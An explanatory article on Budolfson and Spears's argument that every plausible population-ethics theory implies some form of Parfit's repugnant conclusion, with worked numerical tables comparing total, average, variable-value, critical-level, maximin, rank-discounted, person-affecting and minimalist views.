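# Budolfson and Spears on why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable

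## What is the repugnant conclusion, and which theories were thought to avoid it?

The repugnant conclusion is the claim that a world of excellent lives is worse than some far larger world in which every life is barely worth living. It belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting both how many people ever live and how well they live. Many people find the conclusion very hard to accept, and since the 1980s philosophers and economists have worked hard to find a theory that does not imply it. In *Why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable* (2018), the philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears argued that every plausible theory implies the conclusion in some form, so implying it cannot count against any one theory in particular.

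The repugnant conclusion is that, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger imaginable population that would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave this classic statement in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, quoted in Ryberg's *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019). Philosophers usually call the first population A and the second Z. The phrase "other things being equal" limits the comparison to welfare. As Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, theorists hold fixed whatever else might matter, such as whether people get what they deserve.

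### Measuring lives and populations

Philosophers call a theory that ranks populations from better to worse an axiology, and economists call it a social ordering. Such a theory needs a number for each life, called lifetime welfare, which measures how well the whole life goes for the person who lives it. Zero marks a neutral life. Spears and Budolfson (2021) write in *Repugnant conclusions* that if welfare is a matter of experience, a neutral life is as good as one with no experiences. A life "barely worth living" then has a small positive welfare, which the literature writes as ε.

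Such a life could be quiet and a little dull. It could also hold great joys and terrible suffering that almost cancel out. The 2018 paper takes this possibility from the philosopher Douglas Portmore, in a passage reprinted in Ajantaival (2022), *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*. On some theories, adding a life that is neutral for the person who lives it, or even somewhat good for them, makes the world worse.

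Welfare within a population is usually unequal, so a theory also needs a way to summarize its distribution. The equally distributed equivalent is the welfare level that, if everyone had it, would make a population of the same size equally good. Suppose there are two people, one at 4 and one at 100. For a utilitarian, the equivalent is the average, 52. Someone who gives extra weight to the worse off might instead average the square roots of welfare, 2 and 10, to get 6, and then square that to get 36. If only the worst-off person matters, the equivalent is 4. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, liken the equivalent to the body mass index, which lets us compare the weights of people of different heights.

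The equivalent matters because, under four assumptions, a ranking of populations depends only on it and on their size. First, the ranking must cover every pair of populations and be transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). Second, it must not depend on who has which level of welfare. Third, tiny changes in welfare must not cause jumps in the ranking. Fourth, in populations of the same size, raising someone's welfare without lowering anyone else's must count as an improvement. Spears and Budolfson describe all four as uncontroversial among economists, though they cite philosophers who have explored giving up some of them.

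### Six theories, one pair of populations

Suppose A has 10 people at welfare 100 and Z has 2,000 people at welfare 1. In the table, n is the number of people and u₁ to uₙ are their welfare levels. Economists often apply a function to welfare first, so that gains to the worse off can count for more. The table omits this step.

| Theory | Value of a population | Value of A | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
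| Total utilitarianism | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n | 100 | 1 |
| Variable-value utilitarianism | f(n) × average welfare, here with f(n) = 100n / (n + 100) | 909 | 95 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c), here with c = 5 | 950 | −8,000 |
| Maximin | the lowest welfare level in the population | 100 | 1 |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | βu₍₁₎ + β²u₍₂₎ + … + βⁿu₍ₙ₎, counting up from the worst off, here with β = 0.9 | 586 | 9 |

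Only total utilitarianism ranks Z above A. In this example it does so whenever Z has more than 1,000 people, and however good A is, it ranks a large enough Z higher.

Total utilitarianism also implies a harsher result, the very repugnant conclusion, which the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius introduced in 2003 and restated in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). For any equal population with very high welfare, and any number of lives with very negative welfare, there is a better population that contains all of those terrible lives plus enough barely good ones. In the numbers above, 50 people at −100 subtract 5,000 from the total, and 6,001 people at welfare 1 bring it back up to 1,001. That beats A by one point, even though the 50 people need not have existed. A few philosophers were willing to accept the repugnant conclusion, but Arrhenius showed that one of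 the arguments leading to it still poses a problem for theories that have to avoid only the very repugnant version.

Under average utilitarianism, A is always better than Z, because Z's average welfare stays at 1 however many people it contains. But the theory also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that it is sometimes better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add people whose lives are worth living. Adding one person at −100 to A lowers the average to about 82, while adding ten people at 1 lowers it to 50.5, so the theory favors adding the person at −100.

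Variable-value utilitarianism, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng developed in the 1980s, is a compromise between the total and average views. It multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises steeply at first and then flattens out below a ceiling, so it behaves much like the total view in small populations and like the average view in large ones. With the function in the table, a population at welfare 1 can never be worth as much as 100, while A is worth 909. This theory too has a drawback. Adding one member at welfare 1 to A lowers its value from 909 to 902, although the new member has a life worth living and harms nobody. This violates the Mere Addition Principle, which holds that adding a life worth living never makes things worse if everyone else's welfare is unchanged.

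Critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984, modifies the total view by subtracting a critical level c from each life's welfare before adding up. With c at 5, lives at welfare 1 fall below the critical level, so adding more of them to Z makes it worse. But lives just above the critical level still add up, and 951 people at welfare 6 are better than A, by 951 to 950. Greaves calls this the Weak Repugnant Conclusion and describes a dilemma about where to set c. Raising c makes the conclusion easier to accept, because the lives just above c are better, but it also means that adding good lives makes the world worse in more cases. With c at 50, adding 151 people at welfare 49 is worse than adding one person at −100.

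Maximin ranks populations by their worst-off member, and the worst-off member of Z is at 1 however large Z is. Its drawback is that it ignores gains to everyone else. If 1,999 of the people in Z rose from 1 to 100 and the last one stayed at 1, the maximin value would still be 1.

In 2014 the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed a milder related theory, rank-discounted utilitarianism. It ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's welfare by a smaller weight than the last, starting with 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. These weights never add up to more than 9, so no population in which everyone has welfare 1 can be worth more than 9. Asheim and Zuber proved that the theory avoids Parfit's version of the conclusion, but it too violates the Mere Addition Principle. If a person with welfare 1 is added to A, that person ranks first and the ten excellent lives each move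 back one place, which lowers the total value from 586 to 528.

### Ng's theorem and the older understanding

Parfit was not satisfied with any of the theories he examined, and he hoped that someone would find a better one, which he called Theory X. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, replied that Theory X does not exist, because two attractive principles together imply the repugnant conclusion. These are the Mere Addition Principle and Non-Antiegalitarianism. Under Non-Antiegalitarianism, a population is better than another of the same size if it is perfectly equal and has higher total welfare.

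The proof takes two steps, illustrated here with the populations in the table. Adding 1,990 people at welfare 0.5 to A gives A+, which has 2,000 people and a total welfare of 1,995. By the Mere Addition Principle, A+ is no worse than A. The second step compares A+ with Z, which also has 2,000 people, all at welfare 1, for a total of 2,000. Z is better than A+ because its welfare is equally distributed and its total is higher. Since A+ is at least as good as A, Z is also better than A. The same proof works for any small welfare level ε, since one can add enough people at half of ε and then level everyone to ε. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives the same argument in many small stages, each with a slightly lower quality of life than the last.

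All five theories that put A above Z avoid the repugnant conclusion by rejecting mere addition. Theodore Sider's Geometrism, which he constructed as a counterexample and not as a serious proposal, avoids it by rejecting the other principle instead. Under Geometrism, the best-off person's welfare counts in full and each further happy person's counts for less. Suppose that each person's weight is half the previous one's, and that Jim is at 100 and Bob at 20. The pair is worth 100 + 10 = 110. If both were at 65, they would be equal and have a higher total, but they would be worth only 65 + 32.5 = 97.5, so Geometrism ranks the unequal outcome higher. As Greaves remarks, even people who see no value in equality do not normally think that inequality is positively good.

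So the standard lesson became that a theory can avoid the repugnant conclusion only by giving up some other attractive principle. Later theorems, several of them by Arrhenius, strengthened this result. Some replace mere addition with a ban on sadistic conclusions, so they also apply to people who reject mere addition. Ng's own variable-value theory met all of Parfit's requirements except mere addition, which by his account it violated only in the less compelling cases. He still thought this was too much to give up, so he recommended the total view for impartial comparisons and accepted the repugnant conclusion with it.

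### The new claim, in three papers

Budolfson and Spears argue that accepting these drawbacks does not let a theory avoid the repugnant conclusion. They agree that average utilitarianism ranks A above Z, as the table shows. But the usual definitions compare A alone with Z alone, while a real choice adds people to a world that already contains others, even if those others are all dead. Once the definition allows for these unaffected people, they argue, even average utilitarianism implies a repugnant conclusion, and extending the definition further brings in the remaining theories. They concede that a looser definition will apply to more theories than a strict one, but they think it important that theirs applies to all of them. The significance of their result therefore depends heavily on whether the looser definition still describes what bothered Parfit.

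Every impossibility theorem that Greaves surveys assumes that a theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion or some close relative of it. Without that requirement, none of the theorems rules out every theory, because total utilitarianism satisfies all their other conditions.

The argument first appeared in the 2018 paper, a working paper for philosophers from the Climate Futures Initiative at Princeton University. Budolfson and Spears later wrote that its central proof covers any ranking that is transitive, ignores people's identities and meets two more conditions. The first is that a larger, perfectly equal population is better than a smaller one if everyone in the larger population has higher, positive welfare. The second is that adding enough people at a single welfare level moves the equally distributed equivalent of the whole population towards that level. The paper also covers theories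 that give up some of the usual assumptions, including transitivity. Ajantaival, who defends views on which only reducing bad things counts, finds three claims in its closing pages: that no leading welfare-based theory avoids the very repugnant conclusion, that no other welfare-based theory in the literature avoids an extended version of it, and that the extended version is just as repugnant.

*Social Choice and Welfare* published the version for economists in March 2021. It defines the terms formally and proves, in an appendix, a main theorem about the very repugnant conclusion and a supporting proposition about the extended one. Spears and Budolfson note there that the 2018 paper does not contain these formal results, so the two papers give related proofs from somewhat different axioms. When readers asked about the article in an Effective Altruism Forum thread (Pablo, 2021, *Spears & Budolfson,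 'Repugnant conclusions'*), Spears wrote that a companion paper for philosophers was still in progress.

The 2022 chapter, in *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, describes the proofs without repeating them. Much of it concerns public policy, where Budolfson and Spears argue that rival theories agree more often than their reputation suggests. Their main example is climate policy. The rest explains the philosophical argument in plain language and considers why the conclusion seems repugnant. They suggest that the repugnance may come from any trade in which enough of something slight outweighs something very important. If they are right, hardly any proof is needed, because a plausible theory has to allow some trades of that kind.

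## How does counting unaffected people bring the conclusion back?

The formal argument starts by changing the definition of the repugnant conclusion. In Parfit's comparison, and in the formal versions that economists later wrote, nobody exists besides the people in A or the people in Z. Spears and Budolfson let both worlds also contain other people, whose existence and welfare are the same in either world. These people, who may be dead or very far away, form the base population. A definition that allows no base population is restricted, and one that allows any base population, including none, is unrestricted.

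In the table below, (n at h) stands for n people who all have welfare h, a plus sign combines groups into one world, and ≻ means "is better than". The welfare levels are h for an excellent life, ε for a life barely worth living, and t, which is below zero, for a terrible life. B is the base population.

| | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Repugnant conclusion | For any h, n and ε, there is an m such that (m at ε) ≻ (n at h) | For any h, n and ε, there are an m and a B such that (m at ε) + B ≻ (n at h) + B |
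| Very repugnant conclusion | For any h, n, t, k and ε, there is an m such that (m at ε) + (k at t) ≻ (n at h) | For any h, n, t, k and ε, there are an m and a B such that (m at ε) + (k at t) + B ≻ (n at h) + B |

The restricted repugnant conclusion is that enough lives at ε (ε-lives) would make a better world than any given number of excellent lives. The unrestricted one is that, for any given number of excellent lives, there is some background B to which adding enough ε-lives would be better than adding the excellent lives. Because a single such background suffices, a theory can favor the excellent lives against almost every background and still imply the unrestricted conclusion. Since B may be empty, every theory that implies the restricted conclusion also implies the unrestricted one.

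### Three choices

Budolfson and Spears show the difference with three choices. The illustrative numbers here reuse the earlier populations, A with 10 people at 100 and Z with 2,000 people at 1, and add a base of 1,000 people at −10. Each cell gives the value of the world with A, then the world with Z, with the better one in bold.

| Choice | Total view | Average view | Variable-value view |
|---|---|---|---|
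| 1. A or Z alone | 1,000 or **2,000** | **100** or 1 | **909** or 95 |
| 2. A or Z added to the base | −9,000 or **−8,000** | −8.9 or **−2.7** | −811 or **−258** |
| 3. As in 2, but everyone in Z is at 0 | **−9,000** or −10,000 | −8.9 or **−3.3** | −811 or **−323** |

Only the total view ranks Z higher in choice 1, which is Parfit's comparison, but all three theories rank Z higher in choice 2. Adding ten excellent lives to a thousand miserable ones raises average welfare only a little, while adding 2,000 lives at welfare level 1 raises it most of the way to zero. The variable-value view behaves like the average view in large populations, as Arrhenius (2000) notes in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, and with 1,010 people its multiplier is already 91 out of a possible 100.

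Choice 3 divides the theories the opposite way. Neutral lives add nothing to a total, so the total view ranks A higher. But adding them to a miserable base population raises average wellbeing, so the other two theories rank Z higher.

The definitions require ε to be positive, which strictly excludes lives at zero, so Spears and Budolfson give a case with slightly positive lives. The base is 10 people at −10, and the options are to add 10 people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. Adding the better lives gives an average of −0.5, and adding the ε-lives gives about −0.01, so the average view favors the ε-lives. The totals are −10 and −99.99, so the total view favors the better lives. The average view would favor the ε-lives even if there were only 190 of them, whereas the total view would favor them only if there were more than 90 million. The average view therefore gives a repugnant verdict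 in some cases where the total view does not. Spears and Budolfson infer that the repugnant conclusion gives no reason to prefer average-type theories to additive ones.

The base does not have to be miserable. As another illustration, if the base is 10,000 billion people with lives slightly worth living, at 0.5 each, adding 10 billion people at 100 brings the average to about 0.599. Adding 10 billion people at −100 and 6,000 billion at 1 instead brings it to about 0.625. On the average view, the second addition is better despite its terrible lives, so this is an instance of the very repugnant conclusion. Without the base, the first addition would rank higher, with an average of 100 compared with less than 1 for the second.

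Bill Anglin pointed out this problem for the average view in *The Repugnant Conclusion* (1977), which responded to an unpublished manuscript of Parfit's seven years before *Reasons and Persons* appeared. Budolfson and Spears quote his remark that "in some cases the average principle also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion", and credit him with noticing examples like choice 2. Arrhenius later named a condition equivalent to the unrestricted repugnant conclusion the Strong Quality Addition Principle. According to Spears and Budolfson, Anglin showed that both the total and the average view imply this principle, and Arrhenius extended the proof to Ng's variable-value theory.

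Spears and Budolfson believe that nobody had stated an equivalent of the unrestricted *very* repugnant conclusion before, though it too resembles earlier work. In his 2011 paper, Arrhenius used a Weak Quality Addition Condition, which compares adding excellent lives with adding suffering lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. He noted that total utilitarianism violates it. The 2021 article's more distinctive contribution is a theorem that covers a whole class of theories at once.

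### Aggregation and the theorem

The main premise of the theorem is an axiom called Aggregation. Take any fixed group of people, however well or badly off, and add n people who are all at one welfare level x. Aggregation requires that, once n is large enough, the combined population is worse than an equal population of the same size slightly above x, and better than one slightly below x. Formally, for any group G with g members, any level x and any margin δ > 0, there is a number n* such that, for every n ≥ n*,

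(n + g at x + δ) ≻ (n at x) + G ≻ (n + g at x − δ).

As more people at x are added, the equally distributed equivalent of the whole population approaches x, and G affects it less and less. On the average view, for example, if G is ten people at 100 and x is 0.5, adding 9,941 people at 0.5 is enough to bring the average just below 0.6.

The total view also satisfies Aggregation, since it ranks populations of equal size by their average welfare. More generally, a theory satisfies Aggregation if it ranks populations of the same size by the sum of everyone's welfare, or by a sum that gives extra weight to the worse off in the same way at every size. The total, average, variable-value and critical-level views all satisfy it, as do their prioritarian and egalitarian versions, which favor the worse off in different ways.

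Such sums are useful to economists because, when a policy does not change how many people exist, they can ignore everyone it leaves unaffected. They can judge whether to tax the rich to help the poor, or whether to spend more on younger or older children, without knowing how well people lived in a distant place or century. Spears and Budolfson show that this independence, their basic axioms, and a technical limit on how the weighting may change with population size together imply Aggregation.

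The 2022 chapter uses a closely related axiom, Convergence in Equivalence. According to Budolfson and Spears, rejecting it means holding that an arbitrarily tiny fraction of a population can matter more to its value than the vast majority. Some theories, such as maximin, do imply this, so the theorem does not cover them.

Aggregation does not distinguish good lives from bad ones, so the theorem needs another premise about the zero point. Either of two "sign axioms" will do:

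- Egalitarian dominance: if everyone in two perfectly equal populations has positive welfare, and one population is both larger and better off, then that one is better.
- Egalitarian priority for lives worth living: a perfectly equal population with positive welfare is better than a perfectly equal population with negative welfare, whatever their sizes.

Both sign axioms are much weaker than the Mere Addition Principle because they compare only populations without inequality. The average view violates mere addition when adding a good life lowers the average. That cannot happen when neither population contains inequality, and the average view satisfies both axioms.

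Spears and Budolfson's Theorem 1 states that any complete and transitive ranking that ignores people's identities, satisfies Aggregation and satisfies at least one sign axiom implies the unrestricted very repugnant conclusion. If the ranking satisfies egalitarian dominance, the base population can consist entirely of people with positive welfare. The proof does not assume that the ranking is free of jumps or that raising one person's welfare is an improvement. The theorem has the same three-part structure as Ng's, with a sign axiom in place of mere addition, Aggregation in place of Non-Antiegalitarianism, and an unrestricted conclusion in place of Parfit's.

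The proof applies Aggregation twice. With the welfare levels from the last example, the choice is between adding 10 billion people at 100 and adding 10 billion at −100 together with many people at 1. The base is 0.5, which lies between zero and ε, and the margin is 0.15. The margin has to be small enough that the base plus the margin (0.65) is less than ε minus the margin (0.85).

1. Put enough people at 0.5 into the base that the excellent lives and the base together are worse than an equal population of the same size at 0.65. Aggregation guarantees that some number is enough. For the average view, 10,000 billion is, since the average is then 0.599.
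2. Keep that base and turn to the other option. The base and the terrible lives now form a fixed group, so Aggregation applies again, and with enough ε-lives the whole population is better than an equal one of the same size at 0.85. With 40,000 billion ε-lives, the average is 0.88.
3. Compare the two equal populations. One has 50,010 billion people at 0.85 and the other has 10,010 billion at 0.65. By egalitarian dominance, the larger and better-off population is better.
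4. Join the comparisons by transitivity. The base with the terrible lives and the ε-lives is better than everyone at 0.85, which is better than everyone at 0.65, which is better than the base with the excellent lives.

If a theory satisfies only the other sign axiom, the base level must be negative, and the margin must be small enough to keep the population in step 1 below zero. Step 3 then compares a positive equal population with a negative one. In either version, the proof leaves a margin on both sides, so it uses more ε-lives than the average view needs (6,000 billion were enough above).

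The argument uses the base in step 1. Ten billion people at 100, taken alone, have an equivalent of 100, and the axioms can't lower it unless many other people are added. How much the theorem matters for the search for a theory therefore depends on whether it is fair to include those people.

### Is the base population irrelevant?

Spears and Budolfson connect the theorem to that search through what they call a conditional claim about repugnance. If implying a restricted repugnant conclusion is enough to disqualify a theory, so is implying the otherwise identical unrestricted conclusion. They argue that unrestricted conclusions are too widespread to disqualify the theories that imply them, so restricted conclusions cannot disqualify a theory either.

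Their main argument for the claim is that real choices always leave some people unaffected, at least the dead. Parfit wrote that the questions of population ethics arise most clearly when we compare the more distant futures that different rates of population growth would produce. Those futures all share a past. In 2005 the economist Partha Dasgupta went further, calling choices with no base population "Genesis problems" and dismissing them as the wrong problem because "we are here." Spears and Budolfson do not dismiss such choices, but they see no reason to give them a special status.

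Budolfson and Spears also point to existence independence, the principle that adding the same people to two populations never changes which of the two is better. If this principle is true, the restricted and unrestricted conclusions are equivalent.

An averagist will reject that principle, and can do so consistently. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, describes average utilitarianism as the typical "context-sensitive" theory. On such a theory, a life's contribution to the value of a population depends on who else is in it, so adding a good life can make things worse and adding a bad life can make them better. Existence independence is therefore of little use against an averagist. If it is true, the average and variable-value views are false, and rejecting them doesn't require a theorem about repugnance. If it is false, a base population can affect which addition is better.

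Spears and Budolfson say that one can accept their conditional claim without accepting any independence principle, and this is the better defense. A base population may affect which option is better without affecting what is repugnant about choosing it. Suppose someone rejects the total view because it would give up ten billion excellent lives for enough drab ones. In the example with 10,000 billion people at 0.5, the average view makes the same exchange and also accepts ten billion lives of suffering. The people in the base gain nothing from this. An averagist can explain the verdict by pointing out that the average goes up, but a totalist can likewise explain the original verdict by pointing out that the total goes up. It is hard to see why only one of these explanations should remove the repugnance.

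Averagists can still reply that the example differs from Parfit's comparison, in which one whole world is excellent and the other is drab. In the example, even the world with the excellent lives is almost entirely drab, since only about one person in a thousand has a life at 100. Arrhenius holds that people find it unacceptable that, however many excellent lives a world contains, some world of very poor lives is better than it. The average view never implies this about whole populations, so someone whose intuition concerns whole worlds can deny the conditional claim without contradiction. Denying it is much harder for someone whose intuition concerns which lives to create. Intuitions about future generations are more naturally understood in this second way, because future people always join a world where others have already lived.

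A different worry is that only rather special bases produce the result. For the average view it is possible to work out which ones. Suppose the base has N people with average welfare b, and the choice is between adding n excellent lives at h, which is above b, and adding lives at ε. If b is at or above ε, no number of ε-lives is enough. If b is below ε, enough of them will win whenever

N > n × (h − ε) / (ε − b).

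In the example this comes to 1,980 billion people. With a base at −10 it would be 90 billion. Adding terrible lives does not change the condition, though it raises the number of ε-lives required. So the average view gives the repugnant verdict only when people in the base are, on average, worse off than someone whose life is barely worth living, and the smaller ε is, the lower the base's average welfare has to be. Under the total view, adding more than n × h / ε of the ε-lives is enough with any base. The unrestricted definition treats the two theories alike, and an averagist can fairly object that the total view gives the repugnant verdict in more cases.

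The best answer is that the original test also allowed unlikely cases. Parfit asked only whether some "imaginable" population of drab lives would be better, and philosophers rejected the total view for what it implies about worlds that nobody expects to face. If one imaginary case is enough to count against the total view, one imaginary base of unaffected people should be enough to count against the average view.

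Spears and Stefánsson (2021) also give a more direct answer for variable-value views in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*. They assume some very weak instances of mere addition and plausible figures for the size and welfare of the world's population over time. They find that these views then have implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion. The result does not apply to an averagist who rejects even the weak instances of mere addition. Such a person can still say that the average view goes wrong only in worlds much worse than ours, but would then also have to judge the total view by how it does in worlds like ours.

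## Do critical-level, worst-off-first and person-affecting views escape?

Critical-level utilitarianism, maximin and rank-discounted utilitarianism avoid the very repugnant conclusion even when its definition allows a base population, so the theorem about that conclusion does not apply to them. To cover these views, Spears and Budolfson define a wider conclusion, in which the tiny benefits can also go to people who already exist.

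### Why the theorem does not apply

A critical-level view satisfies Aggregation, but it violates both sign axioms if its critical level c is above zero. With c at 5, a thousand people at welfare 2 have a total value of −3,000, and ten people at welfare 1 have a total value of −40. The view therefore ranks the smaller, worse-off population higher, which violates egalitarian dominance. It also ranks the thousand people below one person at −100, whose life has a value of −105, and this violates the other sign axiom. Because the view is additive, a base population doesn't affect any comparison, so no base can make lives below c worth adding.

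Spears and Budolfson ask whether preferring fewer and worse lives is also a repugnant conclusion. They note that published definitions disagree about whether the low-welfare population must be the larger one, and they think preferring that population is at least as repugnant when it is smaller. This is a real problem for the view, but it is closer to the Sadistic Conclusion than to Parfit's worry about huge numbers of drab lives.

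The philosopher John Broome measures welfare from the critical level, c, so that c counts as zero. On that scale the sign axioms hold and the theorem applies, but the "barely positive" lives are then those just above c. Broome finds this result unintuitive but tolerable.

Maximin and rank-discounting satisfy the sign axioms but fail Aggregation. Suppose one person has a welfare of −100 and we keep adding people with a welfare of 1. Under maximin, the equally distributed equivalent stays at −100 instead of approaching 1. Under rank-discounting, with the weights used earlier, the worst-off person always has at least a tenth of the total weight, so the equivalent never rises above −9.1.

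Rank-discounting escapes only narrowly. In another illustration, the base is 100 people at 1,000. Adding ten people at 100 moves everyone in the base back ten places and gives a value of 3,724. Adding one person at −100 and one at 1 moves them back only two places and gives 7,201, so the theory ranks the second addition higher. It avoids the very repugnant conclusion only because the definition covers any number of excellent lives, including just one. The theory never favors such an exchange when a single excellent life is at stake and ε is small enough.

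### Tiny benefits for people who already exist

An ε-change either adds one new life with welfare ε or raises one existing person's welfare by ε. Each person can receive at most one such change, so the gains cannot build up into a large benefit for anyone. The 2018 paper, in a passage that Ajantaival reprints, gives the example of slightly improving a tiny headache.

The extended very repugnant conclusion is that, for any numbers of excellent and terrible lives and any ε, there are a base population and a number of ε-changes for which the following holds: creating at least that many terrible lives and making the ε-changes is better than creating at least that many excellent lives. The very repugnant conclusion is the special case in which every ε-change is a new life. Any theory that implies it therefore implies the extended version as well. (The article's appendix states this implication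 backwards, but the proof needs only the correct direction.)

Suppose we can either create ten lives at welfare level 100, or create ten lives at −100 and raise the welfare of each of the N people in the base population by 0.01. The table gives the change in value from each option.

| View | Ten terrible lives, plus the gains | Ten excellent lives | The terrible lives win if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.01N − 1,000 | 1,000 | N > 200,000 |
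| Critical-level | 0.01N − 1,000 − 10c | 1,000 − 10c | N > 200,000 |
| Created misery counts, created happiness does not | 0.01N − 1,000 | 0 | N > 100,000 |

The critical level c cancels out because both options create ten people. The average and variable-value views agree with the total view here because the two worlds are equally large, so whichever has the higher total also has the higher average. The base people can have any level of welfare, even bliss. Ajantaival calls that case "Creating hell to please the blissful", a description he takes from Magnus Vinding, another writer on suffering-focused ethics.

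The last row is a common kind of person-affecting view. On such views, roughly, what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist or will exist anyway, though many defenders add that creating a miserable life is bad. With that addition, the base need be only half as large as on the total view, because giving up the excellent lives doesn't count as a loss. On a stricter version, which ignores everyone whose existence depends on the choice, the exchange would be acceptable as soon as one person gained 0.01.

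Budolfson and Spears write that the 2018 paper also derives the extended conclusion for person-affecting and non-transitive theories. A machine-written catalogue abstract of the Spears and Budolfson paper adds incomplete theories, which leave some pairs of populations unranked. The claim cannot hold for all person-affecting views, because it depends on adding up small gains. One such view ranks an outcome as better if its largest individual complaint is smaller. Someone created at −100 has a complaint of 100, while nobody in the base loses more than 0.01 if the gains do not happen, so the exchange is worse on this view however large the base is.

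But comparing complaints this way can lead to cycles. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal have welfare 1, 2 and 3 in outcome X, then 2, 3 and 1 in Y, and 3, 1 and 2 in Z. Between X and Y, Cal has the largest complaint, a loss of 2 under Y, so X is better. By the same reasoning, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. The view also treats these outcomes as unequal although they contain the same three welfare levels, so it violates anonymity as well as transitivity. Many people would find these violations harder to accept than a dependence on small gains.

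### The proof for worst-off-first views

The 2021 article proves the extended conclusion for a precisely defined class of theories. Its main premise, Minimal Equality Preference, keeps only the first half of Aggregation: for any G, x and δ, once n is large enough,

(n + g at x + δ) ≻ (n at x) + G.

In other words, a slight gain for enough people at one level can make up for whatever the members of G lose by moving to that level. Maximin satisfies this axiom because the lowest level on the left is always higher than the lowest level on the right. Rank-discounting satisfies it because, once n is large, any well-off members of G come so far down the ranking that they have almost no weight.

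Spears and Budolfson's Proposition 1 states that any theory satisfying this axiom and the four basic assumptions listed earlier implies the extended very repugnant conclusion. The proposition does not require a sign axiom because the people who receive ε-changes need not have lives near zero.

The proof takes one step. Let t be the welfare of the terrible lives and h that of the excellent ones. Set x at t − ε and the margin at ε, and let G be m excellent lives. With enough people in the base, the axiom gives

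(n + m at t) ≻ (n at t − ε) + (m at h).

The right-hand side consists of the excellent lives and a base population just below the terrible level. The left-hand side replaces the excellent lives with m terrible ones and raises everyone in the base by ε. With the numbers above, the base rises from −100.01 to −100. Rank-discounting implies that the left side is better once the base has 90 people, far fewer than the total view needs.

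Under maximin, a gain to the worst-off person is enough to make a population better. If that person is at −200 in the base population and everyone else is well above that, raising them to −199.99 makes the whole population better. The ten new lives at −100 make no difference, and neither do the ten excellent lives that are not created.

The proof is short because its premise is very close to its conclusion. With x just below t, Minimal Equality Preference already implies that tiny gains to enough suffering people outweigh the loss of excellent lives, so anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject the axiom. The proposition is still informative about particular theories, since maximin and rank-discounting satisfy the axiom. Spears and Budolfson add that some theories outside the proposition's scope also imply the extended conclusion, including Sider's Geometrism and maximax,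 which ranks populations by their best-off member.

### Is this still the same repugnance?

The base in this proof affects how bad the conclusion seems. Parfit's case offends many people because it replaces excellent lives with lives barely worth living. In the proof for worst-off-first views, the benefits go to people who are suffering terribly, and many people believe the worst off should be helped first. Someone who holds maximin for that reason may not be troubled that it favors helping the person at −200.

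These theories reject the exchange when the base is well off. Under maximin, the new lives at −100 would be the lowest in the population. Under rank-discounting, they would take the heaviest weights, and gains of 0.01 could never add up to more than 0.09. The definition requires only that some base produce the result, so it groups these theories with the total view, which would make the exchange even for people in bliss. A defender of maximin can reasonably say that this grouping hides an important difference.

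Creating ten terrible lives is much harder to defend. Each person in the base population gains almost nothing and remains in misery, while ten others now suffer who need never have existed. A theory whose main principle is special concern for the worst off should count that suffering against the choice, but maximin gives it no weight as long as someone else is worse off.

A critical-level theorist can reply instead that both worlds in the example contain the same number of people, so the exchange raises the familiar problem of weighing small benefits against great harms, which arises even when nobody's existence is at issue. The theorist can add that a critical-level view achieves the original aim, which was to avoid saying that enough lives barely worth living can make up for the loss of excellent ones.

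Budolfson and Spears accept the connection with fixed populations but draw the opposite lesson from it. They suggest that the repugnance comes from any large trade of quality for quantity. If so, a theory that supports such trades among existing people does not avoid the problem by ruling them out for new people.

Spears and Budolfson draw here on a 2010 result about fixed populations by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden. It shows that plausible theories face either a tyranny of aggregation, in which enough tiny gains can justify a severe loss, or a tyranny of non-aggregation, in which a tiny gain to someone badly off can justify severe losses for everyone else. Maximin is an example of the second, since it implies that raising one person from 1 to 1.01 justifies lowering any number of people from 100 to 1.01. The theorem relies on a consistency condition called Reinforcement,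 which rank-discounting violates, so Spears and Budolfson needed their own proposition to cover that theory. Fleurbaey and Tungodden concluded that one should be cautious about criticizing any theory for its implications in extreme cases.

Their dilemma is good evidence that every theory of this kind has some implication that people dislike. It does not show that these implications are equally bad, and a philosopher may still prefer one tyranny to the other. The broader definition of repugnance therefore makes inescapability easier to prove but leaves more room to compare how repugnant each theory is.

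### Views on which nothing offsets suffering

Ajantaival makes such a comparison to defend minimalist axiologies, which measure value only by the absence of bad things such as suffering or frustrated desire. On these views no life has positive welfare, and the best possible life is one with nothing bad in it. The very repugnant conclusion can't arise, because no number of pleasant lives can make up for a terrible one.

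Both proofs assume that welfare can be positive and that raising it is always an improvement, so they do not cover minimalist views. However, Ajantaival concedes that a similar conclusion follows if an ε-change can be a slight reduction in suffering. In the example, a minimalist who adds up suffering would create the ten lives at −100 if more than 100,000 suffering people in the base each gained 0.01 of relief.

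He argues that this is less repugnant than what other views imply, because the benefit is relief from suffering, not extra pleasure for people who lack nothing. Minimalist views also rule out "rollercoaster" lives, in which slightly more bliss counts as outweighing terrible suffering. He does not find it repugnant at all to fail to create excellent lives, if we imagine those lives as completely isolated, so that nobody misses the friends or partners those people might have been.

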